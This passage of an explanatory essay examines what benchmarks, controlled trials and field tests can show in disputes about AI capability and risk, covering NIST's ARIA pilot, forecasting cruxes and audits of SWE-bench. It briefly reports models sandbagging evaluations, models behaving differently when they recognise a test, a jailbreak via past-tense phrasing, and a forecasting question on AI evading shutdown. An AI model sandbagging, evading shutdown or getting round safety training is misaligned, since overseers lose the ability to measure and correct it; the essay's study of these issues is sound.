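# Benchmarks, Controlled Trials and Field Tests as Evidence in Disputes about AI Capability and Risk

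## What kinds of test are there, and what is each meant to show?

AI evaluation tests artificial intelligence systems to learn what they can do, how they tend to behave and what happens when people use them. Developers use these tests to decide whether to release a model, and governments use them to judge how dangerous one might be. The results can seem to conflict. In 2025, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, succeeded about 80% of the time on benchmark programming tasks that take a skilled person half an hour. But a trial published that year by the research organisation METR found that AI help made experienced programmers 19% slower on complex tasks, though they believed it was making them faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts,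 cites both results.

Both results can be right, because the benchmark measures a model working alone on well-specified tasks, while the trial measures people working with a model. In many disputes about AI capability and risk, each side likewise cites a different kind of test to support a different kind of claim.

### From benchmarks to incident reports

The most tightly controlled test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks run under set conditions and scored by a fixed rule. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark on the same model in the same way should get nearly the same score, and they can repeat the test on new models with little effort. A deployment-like evaluation is somewhat less controlled. Evaluators run it before release and build it to resemble the conditions of use, for instance by simulating an office with work to be done. In one variety, deployment simulation, evaluators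 replay conversations from an earlier model's use and let the new model write the next response.

In a controlled trial, researchers choose at random which people work with AI, or which tasks are done with it. A difference in results larger than chance would produce can then be attributed to the AI rather than to keener or more skilled people having chosen to use it. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent a long, messy, usually real-world task once or a few times and judge the attempt by reading its logs closely.

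The remaining sources of evidence come from releasing the system. In a staged release the developer gives the system to a small group first and widens access if the results are acceptable. Monitoring after release means collecting usage data, complaints and outcomes from all users. An incident report documents a single case in which a system failed or someone misused it in a way that could cause harm.

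Evidence gathered after a system's release also has gaps. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out that a company's internal data can show logins but rarely show how a tool fits into someone's work or when people give up on it. They also note that incident logs arrive late and cover a skewed sample. The skew is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. Incident reports alone also don't show how often incidents happen, since a hundred reports could come from a thousand uses or from a billion.

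A field test is any test with real users, real tasks or live services, whether or not the evaluator randomises anything. A call centre that gives an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its staff is running a controlled trial and a field test at once. Control and realism are therefore separate dimensions. Control is how much the evaluator decides, including who gets the AI, which tasks they do and what else may vary. Realism is how closely the people, tasks and setting match ordinary use. A test can have little of either, as when a visitor to a trade fair types three questions into a demonstration.

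### Four kinds of claim

A phone translation app can illustrate four kinds of claim. A feasibility claim is that a system can do something at least once under good conditions, for example that the app has translated a rental contract correctly. A reliability claim is about how often the system succeeds at a kind of task, such as translating 95 out of 100 restaurant menus correctly. A frequency claim is about how often a behaviour or failure occurs in actual use, for example that one in every thousand translations travellers ask for garbles an allergy warning. An effect claim is about what changes for people or organisations because they use the system, for example that travellers with the app fall ill less often than they would without it.

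One genuine success establishes a feasibility claim, but many failures do not refute it, because the testers may have tested badly. Elicitation is the effort, tools and budget that evaluators spend to get a system's best performance. Better instructions or more attempts can turn a failure into a success, so a negative result means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. Results also depend heavily on the prompts and examples a tester chooses, so, as Bengio and colleagues note, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous thing.

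Reliability and frequency come apart whenever a test contains a different mix of tasks from daily life. Suppose the app garbles 10% of allergy warnings and 1% of everything else. On a test in which half the items are allergy warnings, its error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. If allergy warnings make up only 2% of what travellers ask for, the error rate in use is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.2%. The app is the same in both cases. (Real users also mumble, misspell and ask follow-up questions, which this sum ignores.)

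To show that an AI system has an effect, a test must compare what people achieve with it and what they achieve on the same work without it. The difference is called uplift, and it can be negative, as it was for METR's programmers. A model's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to uplift. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which it did not reliably predict how well people did when they worked with the model.

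### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Multiple-choice questions are a common worry because a model may pick the right option through a shortcut without being able to work out the answer.

Studies of people have the same problem. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a six-stage procedure for evaluating AI in the setting where people will use it. Evaluators ask the people there what they need to know, design a way to observe it, run trials with people (alongside automated tests if they wish), analyse the results, report back, and keep monitoring afterwards. The worked example is a classroom chatbot. School staff worry about over-reliance, which nobody can observe directly, so the evaluators track how often a teacher reviews AI-written quizzes for the required learning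 outcomes. This indicator is sensible but imperfect, because a teacher who stops checking may be relying too much on the AI or may have learnt from experience that the quizzes are fine.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, tasks, places and times. Critics usually fault benchmarks for lacking it, but field tests can lack it too. A trial in one school shows what happened with those teachers and that version of the chatbot, which the developer may have replaced before the results are out. To address this, Schwartz and colleagues propose recruiting large and varied groups, including people who do not use AI at all. They concede that this is slower and more expensive than running scripts, and that many teams could not manage it alone.

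### One application, three tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put the same applications through several kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels. Model testing checks claimed capabilities with a script of prompts. In red teaming, people attack the application to try to make it fail. Field testing examines the good and bad effects that may arise when people use the application normally.

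In the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) tested seven applications from five organisations, using three harmless scenarios that each stood in for a more serious risk. A television chatbot had to discuss a series without spoilers, as a proxy for guarding private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect dietary needs, as a proxy for avoiding harmful bias and other risks of personalisation. A travel planner had to avoid inventing places and routes, as a proxy for not stating falsehoods confidently.

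The meal planner shows how the levels differ in practice. The script had eight prompts, nearly all about the same Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and someone who wanted them as raw as possible. Red teamers had instructions to get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient, or to make the application withhold food advice it should have given. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet, stopped when they felt they had what they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

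NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Each column covers a different application doing a different task, so scores can be compared down a column but not across columns.

| Test level | Travel planner | Television chatbot | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
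| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

The scripted prompts made the travel planner and the television chatbot look safer than they did with ordinary users, and made the meal planner look much worse. Part of the difference could come from who judged, since the levels with human testers average the annotators' ratings with the testers' own opinions, while model testing uses only annotators. But the pattern holds on the annotators' ratings alone, which were 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56 in the field test. The most likely explanation for the meal planner's result is the script, whose eight prompts contain more dietary traps than most people would meet in a month of cooking.

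The table also shows, oddly, that the television chatbot scored worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it. This result is less solid because it depends on the users' questionnaires. The annotators rated the two levels about equally risky, with red teaming slightly riskier.

The pilot was small, with only three prompts in the television script, and NIST was still working on how to attach uncertainty to the scores. Annotators also could not determine whether the application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 uncalibrated ratings. The pilot is good evidence that the three levels can disagree in either direction, but not of how large the disagreement usually is. NIST followed it in September 2026 with a planning manual for evaluations in the same style.

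ARIA's levels use different tasks as well as different people, so a gap between their results is hard to interpret. Schwartz and Waters, who both worked on ARIA's design, have since proposed a cleaner comparison at the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a coalition based at Virginia State University that also produced CIRCLE. FRAME's "sandbox" runs every scenario twice, once with automated scripts and once with a remote panel, which could number thousands, using the AI as they normally would. The system logs how many steps panellists took and whether they used or ignored the AI, overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working. People and a language model then separately score both sets of transcripts with the same rubrics.

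Since the scenario and the rubric stay the same, a difference between the script's results and the panel's points to what people do with the system. A transport company could use that difference to decide which steps in routing or customer notification still need a dispatcher. But the panellists work through someone else's scenario and have no freight of their own to lose, so the sandbox is closer to a deployment-like evaluation than to a field test in a working depot. Schwartz and Waters present a design without trial results, and it is not yet known whether it will predict how deployments turn out better than benchmarks do.

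### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world.

Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. Shortcuts on multiple-choice questions inflate some scores, while sandbagging can lower others. Bengio and colleagues mention experiments in which models sandbagged, meaning they did worse under evaluation than elsewhere. Dangerous abilities are also hard to test fully, because doing so might require prompting the model to do part of the dangerous work. So although Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release often overstate practical usefulness, we can't infer that they also overstate danger.

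A sound benchmark score may still fail to predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment, and they give two examples. In the first, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Researchers found these errors by experiment, so the study supports the slightly weaker claim that the usual benchmarks missed them. The second example comes from actual use, where medical models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Without a rate, this shows that such failures happen but not how often.

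The remaining reason is that nobody can list every way a system will fail before people start using it. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Any tester who thought of this could have checked for it in a minute. A field test would have caught it only if a user happened to phrase a request that way.

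## When does a test result decide between two rival predictions?

A test result favors one of two rival predictions only if it is more probable under that prediction than under the other. If an optimist and a pessimist are equally confident that a new model will pass a coding benchmark, a pass gives no reason to trust one over the other, however impressive the result. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one prediction over the other. It is the probability of the result under the first prediction divided by its probability under the second.

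Suppose forecaster A expects an AI agent to succeed at 80% of the tasks in an accounting office, and forecaster B expects 40%. The office gives the agent ten tasks and it completes five. If each task has a chance p of success, the probability of exactly five successes is 252 × p⁵ × (1 − p)⁵, where 252 is the number of ways to choose which five succeed. That comes to 2.6% under A's prediction and 20.1% under B's, so the result favours B by about 7.6 to 1.

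To update, a reader divides the odds on A by 7.6. Someone who started 90% sure of A, or 9 to 1, ends at about 1.2 to 1, which is 54%. (This treats the tasks as independent. Ten tasks from one chaotic client file would tend to succeed or fail together, and would count for less.)

### Fair and unfair discounts

A may doubt that the test bears on the dispute, perhaps because the office ran an old version of the agent or half the files were in a format it couldn't open. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a fault, and that a fault would make every count from 0 to 10 successes equally likely, at 1/11 or 9.1% each. The probability of five successes is then 0.5 × 2.6% + 0.5 × 9.1% = 5.9% under A's prediction and 0.5 × 20.1% + 0.5 × 9.1% = 14.6% under B's. The ratio drops to about 2.5 to 1, and the reader who started at 90% now ends at 78%.

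A larger test does not remove this doubt. If the agent succeeded at 40 of 100 tasks, exactly as B predicted, the result would favour B by tens of quadrillions to one without the discount, but by only about 9 to 1 with it. Checking that the agent could open the files may therefore be more useful than running another ninety tasks.

Both sides of a dispute can apply such discounts honestly and still end up further apart. Suppose a benchmark favours A by 7.6 to 1 and a field test favours B by 7.6 to 1. A reader who fully trusts the benchmark but half-trusts the field test discounts the field test to 2.5 to 1, so the two results together favour A by about 3 to 1. For a reader with the opposite doubts, they favour B by about 3 to 1. Neither reader has made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree about which test is faulty, and they would need other evidence to settle that.

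Discounting a test result is an evasion when someone objects to the test only because the result was unwelcome. If the agent had completed nine of the ten tasks, the test at face value would have favoured A by about 170 to 1. If A would have accepted that figure, but grants B only 2.5 to 1 for five successes, A is discounting only unfavourable results. Late objections are sometimes right, since people often discover a broken file format only when they read the logs. But a sincere objector can then predict what a repaired test will show, and run it.

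### Writing the terms down first

Preregistration makes this kind of evasion harder. Researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell a prediction from a later explanation. The practice comes from experimental science, but it also works for forecasts about AI. OpenAI, for example, has preregistered forecasts of how a model will behave after release.

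A forecast also needs a resolution criterion, the rule for deciding whether it came true. A good criterion lets people who disagree about everything else agree on the result. Many public forecasts lack one, as the retrospective *2025 in AI predictions* illustrates. It graded Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year as "mostly false", noting that AI's uneven abilities made the claim hard to judge. It graded a prediction by the programmer Victor Taelin as simply "false". Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025, and he defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) as competently as he could.

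Sceptics make loose predictions too. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depicts AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critic's reply, forecasts among other things that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of that year, apart from hype-driven scares. In January 2028, two readers could easily disagree about whether that forecast had come true.

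A vague forecast fits almost any outcome, so no outcome can count much in its favour. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, pointed out in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but argued that specific hypotheses are valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

Even professionals can miss small but important differences in wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts, asked its panel how likely each of several scenarios was to best match reality. It then reported the answers as the probability that each scenario would happen. A reader of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that a scenario can be the best match without coming true, and the institute agreed to correct the report.

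People can also commit in advance to what a result would mean, which makes it harder for them to claim later that the evaluation never mattered. METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The survey asked how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given various hypothetical evaluation results.

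### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, ideally one where their theories predict different results. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, and none thought it was worse. Participants recommended a neutral arbiter and a written agreement that serves "almost as a contract". One arbiter hid from herself which experimental condition was which before she analysed the data.

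The collaborations were less effective at changing minds. About 34% of the scholars reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent. These answers came only from the more successful collaborations, because no one who had started one and abandoned it replied.

Rival theories may also predict little about the same experiment. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, describes this problem. Some theories yield a prediction only with extra assumptions, so their supporters have little confidence in it, and its failure counts little against the theory. A test on which every theory makes a prediction may have little to do with the theories' main claims.

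Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried the approach on AI risk in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), using forecasting questions in place of experiments. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. All 22 forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and met an opponent by video call every fortnight. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

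The two sides' forecasts hardly moved. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had responded to AI during those months, rather than anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the forecasts changed so little, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well.

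The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their forecasts the most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and forecast the most promising. The table gives each group's median probability of a "yes" on three of these questions, with the likelihood ratios implied by those medians.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If yes, favours | If no, favours |
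|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | Sceptics, 1.1 to 1 | Concerned, 1.2 to 1 |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 10% | Concerned, 2.5 to 1 | Sceptics, 1.2 to 1 |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | Concerned, 25 to 1 | Sceptics, 1.3 to 1 |

The coding question hardly separates the groups. The growth question separates them more, but the median participant on each side would not change their forecast of catastrophe whatever the answer. Many saw no clear link between growth and AI risk. A "yes" would show that the concerned group had been better at forecasting growth, which wasn't the dispute. For a result to decide between the two sides, they need to disagree about it because of the theory in question.

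The METR question passes both tests, and Rosenberg and colleagues found it the strongest crux for narrowing disagreement. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, and a "no" would lower the median concerned participant's from 25% to about 23%. Rosenberg and colleagues still expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly one percentage point. Most of that narrowing comes from the "no" case, because both sides think "no" is more likely. A "yes" would widen the typical pair's gap in percentage points, because the concerned member's forecast would rise by more than the sceptic's.

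Before the question was resolved, one sceptic explained why he would discount a "yes". He wrote that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the wording did not require them to harm anyone. That discount is fair by the standard above. It also shows that two people can agree on a question and still have different events in mind for a "yes".

Both sides ranked a question about other people's opinions as more informative than any test of AI systems. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants saw such a change of mind as a sign that their peers had found surprising new information. But a change in the alignment researchers' opinion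 would not have moved the median sceptic, and participants expected that question to widen the gap between the two sides more than any other.

### Rivals who expect the same next few years

The essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in the same month as *AI 2027*, forecasts that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. People from both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop in July 2025. They were surprised to find none, and they wrote up what they agreed on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

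Both camps expect AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Near-perfect scores and a failed booking are therefore compatible with both theories, though an outsider might take the scores as a win for one camp and the failure as a win for the other.

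Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* camp about how wide the gap is between benchmarks and real work. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, so a superhuman score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, would not mean that AI could replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that the gap exists but counts some benchmarks of research and engineering tasks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. For Narayanan, at least, doubt about benchmarks is part of a broader view. He makes the general point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the thesis, that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

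The Asterisk essay names some events on which the two camps' predictions differ. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or at least stopped being useful, if anyone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates for this of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If AI automates AI research, the *AI 2027* camp expects an explosion of capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to slow progress. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

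These are clear tests, but much of the practical argument would be over before either produced a result. An earlier sign could come from personal assistants. According to one participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general one worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is a field outcome with a date, though someone would have to define "worked" before scoring it. When the joint essay came out, the two camps were still developing metrics to distinguish between the futures they predicted.

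### Benchmarks come in first

A benchmark can produce a score within days of a model's release. Field outcomes take months or years, and someone usually has to judge them, as in open-world evaluations such as the CRUX project's. Any running tally of who was right therefore fills up with benchmark results first. Tests of AI forecasters have a similar problem. Good Judgment complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the questions resolved so far lean towards those with the shortest time horizons and those drawn from datasets. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its complaint would apply to most young forecasting contests.

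Early results can favour whichever side treats benchmarks as the measure of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the experts raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. But their median date for AGI, on a demanding definition and assuming that it arrives this century, was still 2050. People who were too cautious about benchmarks may also be too cautious about AGI, or they may be right that benchmark progress and AGI are only loosely connected.

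Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it also notes that someone can expect AGI late and still forecast the same scores as everyone else, because they think the scores mean less. No benchmark result could decide between that person and a rival who forecasts the same scores but expects AGI soon.

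In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A better record on short-term questions might have shown which group to trust about the long term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions and reports that, by mid-2025, the two groups had been about equally accurate.

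*AI 2027* has been graded in more detail than any of these other forecasts, though by the group that published it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The graders averaged over categories so that the 7 of 15 predictions about computing power would not dominate. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%.

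The verdict depends even more on the choice of measure. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It predicted $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Forecasters in a separate survey for 2025 missed in the same directions. They expected a benchmark score of 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%, and they expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Both sets of predictions were too high on the benchmark and too low on revenue, so a critic who looks at only one measure can call them either too bullish or too cautious.

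Even when a result is measured clearly, people can disagree about what was predicted. METR tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's underlying model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph that its writers originally shared, which contained an error. The writers can reasonably say that they meant the model's trajectory, and a critic can just as reasonably hold them to the graph they published.

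The qualitative predictions took more judgement to grade, and the AI Futures Project graded most of them as on pace. *AI 2027* had forecast that deployed chatbots would produce no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, not counting cases where users deliberately provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of its behaviour but not all of it, and the graders left open how much the incident should count against them. An outside arbiter might have been stricter or equally unable to decide.

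AI's speed-up of AI software research also fell behind the prediction in *AI 2027*, mostly because the starting estimate was later revised down. *AI 2027* came out before METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its estimate for early 2025 had therefore been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. Here a field result clearly changed the estimates of people who had relied heavily on benchmarks, although they lowered their estimate of the level of speed-up more than their estimate of how fast it was growing.

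## Why can a benchmark score be both too high and too low?

*AI 2027* and the forecasters surveyed for 2025 both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI systems achieved. However, the benchmark is unreliable in ways the published total doesn't show. Some of its problems reject correct answers, which lowers scores, and the answers to others leaked into the models' training data, which raises them.

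SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub, which a programmer resolved with a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests check whether that change resolves the issue and leaves everything else working, and the model must pass all of them to get credit for the problem.

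### What pushes scores up

The original fixes have been public for years, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for leaked answers. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5 each problem with the fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reproduce what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem statement, word for word on some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 could have given the answers away, OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for that.

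OpenAI first suspected that answers had leaked when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. These examples prove that answers leaked, but they don't show how many points the leaks added to scores.

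Training on similar tasks also raises scores, though whether this distorts them depends on what they are used to show. A learner who has practised on the examiner's route will probably pass the driving test, and her pass is good evidence of how she drives on those streets but weaker evidence of how she would drive on a motorway. Likewise, an agent trained on thousands of small Python bugs may be good at fixing small Python bugs, but its score should not be read as a measure of software engineering in general.

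Clear task statements raise benchmark scores because finding out what someone wants is often a large part of real work. A benchmark task needs a checkable answer, so its author tends to write down what the solver needs to know, whereas a manager might just ask someone to "sort out the Henderson invoice".

Then there are graders that check only part of the job. A program can pass its tests and still be so badly written that nobody wants to maintain it, or fix the case that the tests cover and miss three others. (Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which could move a score in either direction.)

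### What holds scores down

OpenAI also looked at why models kept failing the same problems on SWE-bench Verified. It took 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For one problem, the tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gave the function another name would crash them. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem statement had left out. One problem came from a pull request that had fixed three issues, and its statement described only one of them, but the tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

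About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore solve every fair problem and still score only about 84%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%. But the 31 near-impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth about 6 points. How far these errors cancel out can't be worked out from the total score alone.

OpenAI audited problems that a model kept failing, so the audit was likely to find tests that are too strict but could easily miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

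OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Leaks seem to explain little of that rise, since OpenAI's probes had found them rarer and milder in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. But a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, and a separate panel, with five engineers on each task, judged 249 broken.

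This time the reviewers found overly strict tests and misleading instructions, which can make scores too low, and also tests that an incomplete fix could pass, which can make scores too high. The engineers thought these lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents thought so in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Incidental obstacles can also cause failures that have little to do with ability. In the original SWE-bench, from which OpenAI and its reviewers selected the Verified set, some tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 17.6% of failed attempts on its benchmark of real freelance projects had problems such as corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files. It is debatable whether these should count. A client can't use a file that won't open, but most would ask for another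 copy.

Small budgets matter more as tasks get longer. When Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, launched the Remote Labor Index, agents could spend at most $30 on each project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models can spend up to $50, or $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. Agents also get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, when they need it, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the money runs out. The best success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8% since launch, but the evaluators changed the models and the set-up together, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

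An agent taking a benchmark is also at a disadvantage because it usually works without human help, though the critic partly makes up for this. A new employee who misunderstands an assignment finds out at the first review and corrects the work, but most benchmarks give the final mark at the first review.

### Would anyone merge the code?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often projects would accept AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

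The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, without being told which pull requests came from people. All 47 had gone into the projects years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

On that scale, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The unadjusted figure is the better guide to how often a maintainer will accept a first attempt, while the adjusted one is a fairer measure of quality because it doesn't count the reviewers' inconsistency against the AI. However, the adjustment may be too large or too small.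 If some maintainers recognised the old human fixes and approved them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

Maintainers rejected some pull requests that solved the problem because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code broke something elsewhere in the project, or because it passed the tests without resolving the issue. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

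METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had only one attempt, and better instructions might fix many of the complaints about style. Other conditions of the study favored the agents. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although real projects often require tests, and removed stray debugging files before the review.

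METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the automated tests. When it showed maintainers the 31 pull requests that had failed, which covered 27 problems, it found only one problem on which the tests had rejected acceptable code. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, which asked whether a problem's tests could fail a correct solution, because a pull request can fail an unfair test and still be bad. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could be nearly a fifth of problems. When METR corrected for the rate it found, its main result hardly changed.

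The study is strong evidence that the gap exists but weak evidence about whether it is growing or shrinking, which forecasters would especially like to know. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, which would mean that benchmark trends increasingly overstate progress. But the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that had not been the best on the benchmark at its release. On scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

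An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), pointed to the same problem on larger tasks. METR took 18 real tasks from two big open-source projects and scored an agent's work both with automatic tests and by hand. The agent's code often worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it lacked tests, was badly formatted or was poorly written. METR had spent a few hours improving the agent's instructions, mainly on testing and on submitting work properly, so the result wasn't due to a careless prompt. However, METR's own staff reviewed the work, and they checked only one attempt per task.

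The human solutions to those 18 tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Code quality was already a common reason for rejecting the short changes, and longer changes leave more room for mistakes.

### Adjusting a score for the mix of tasks

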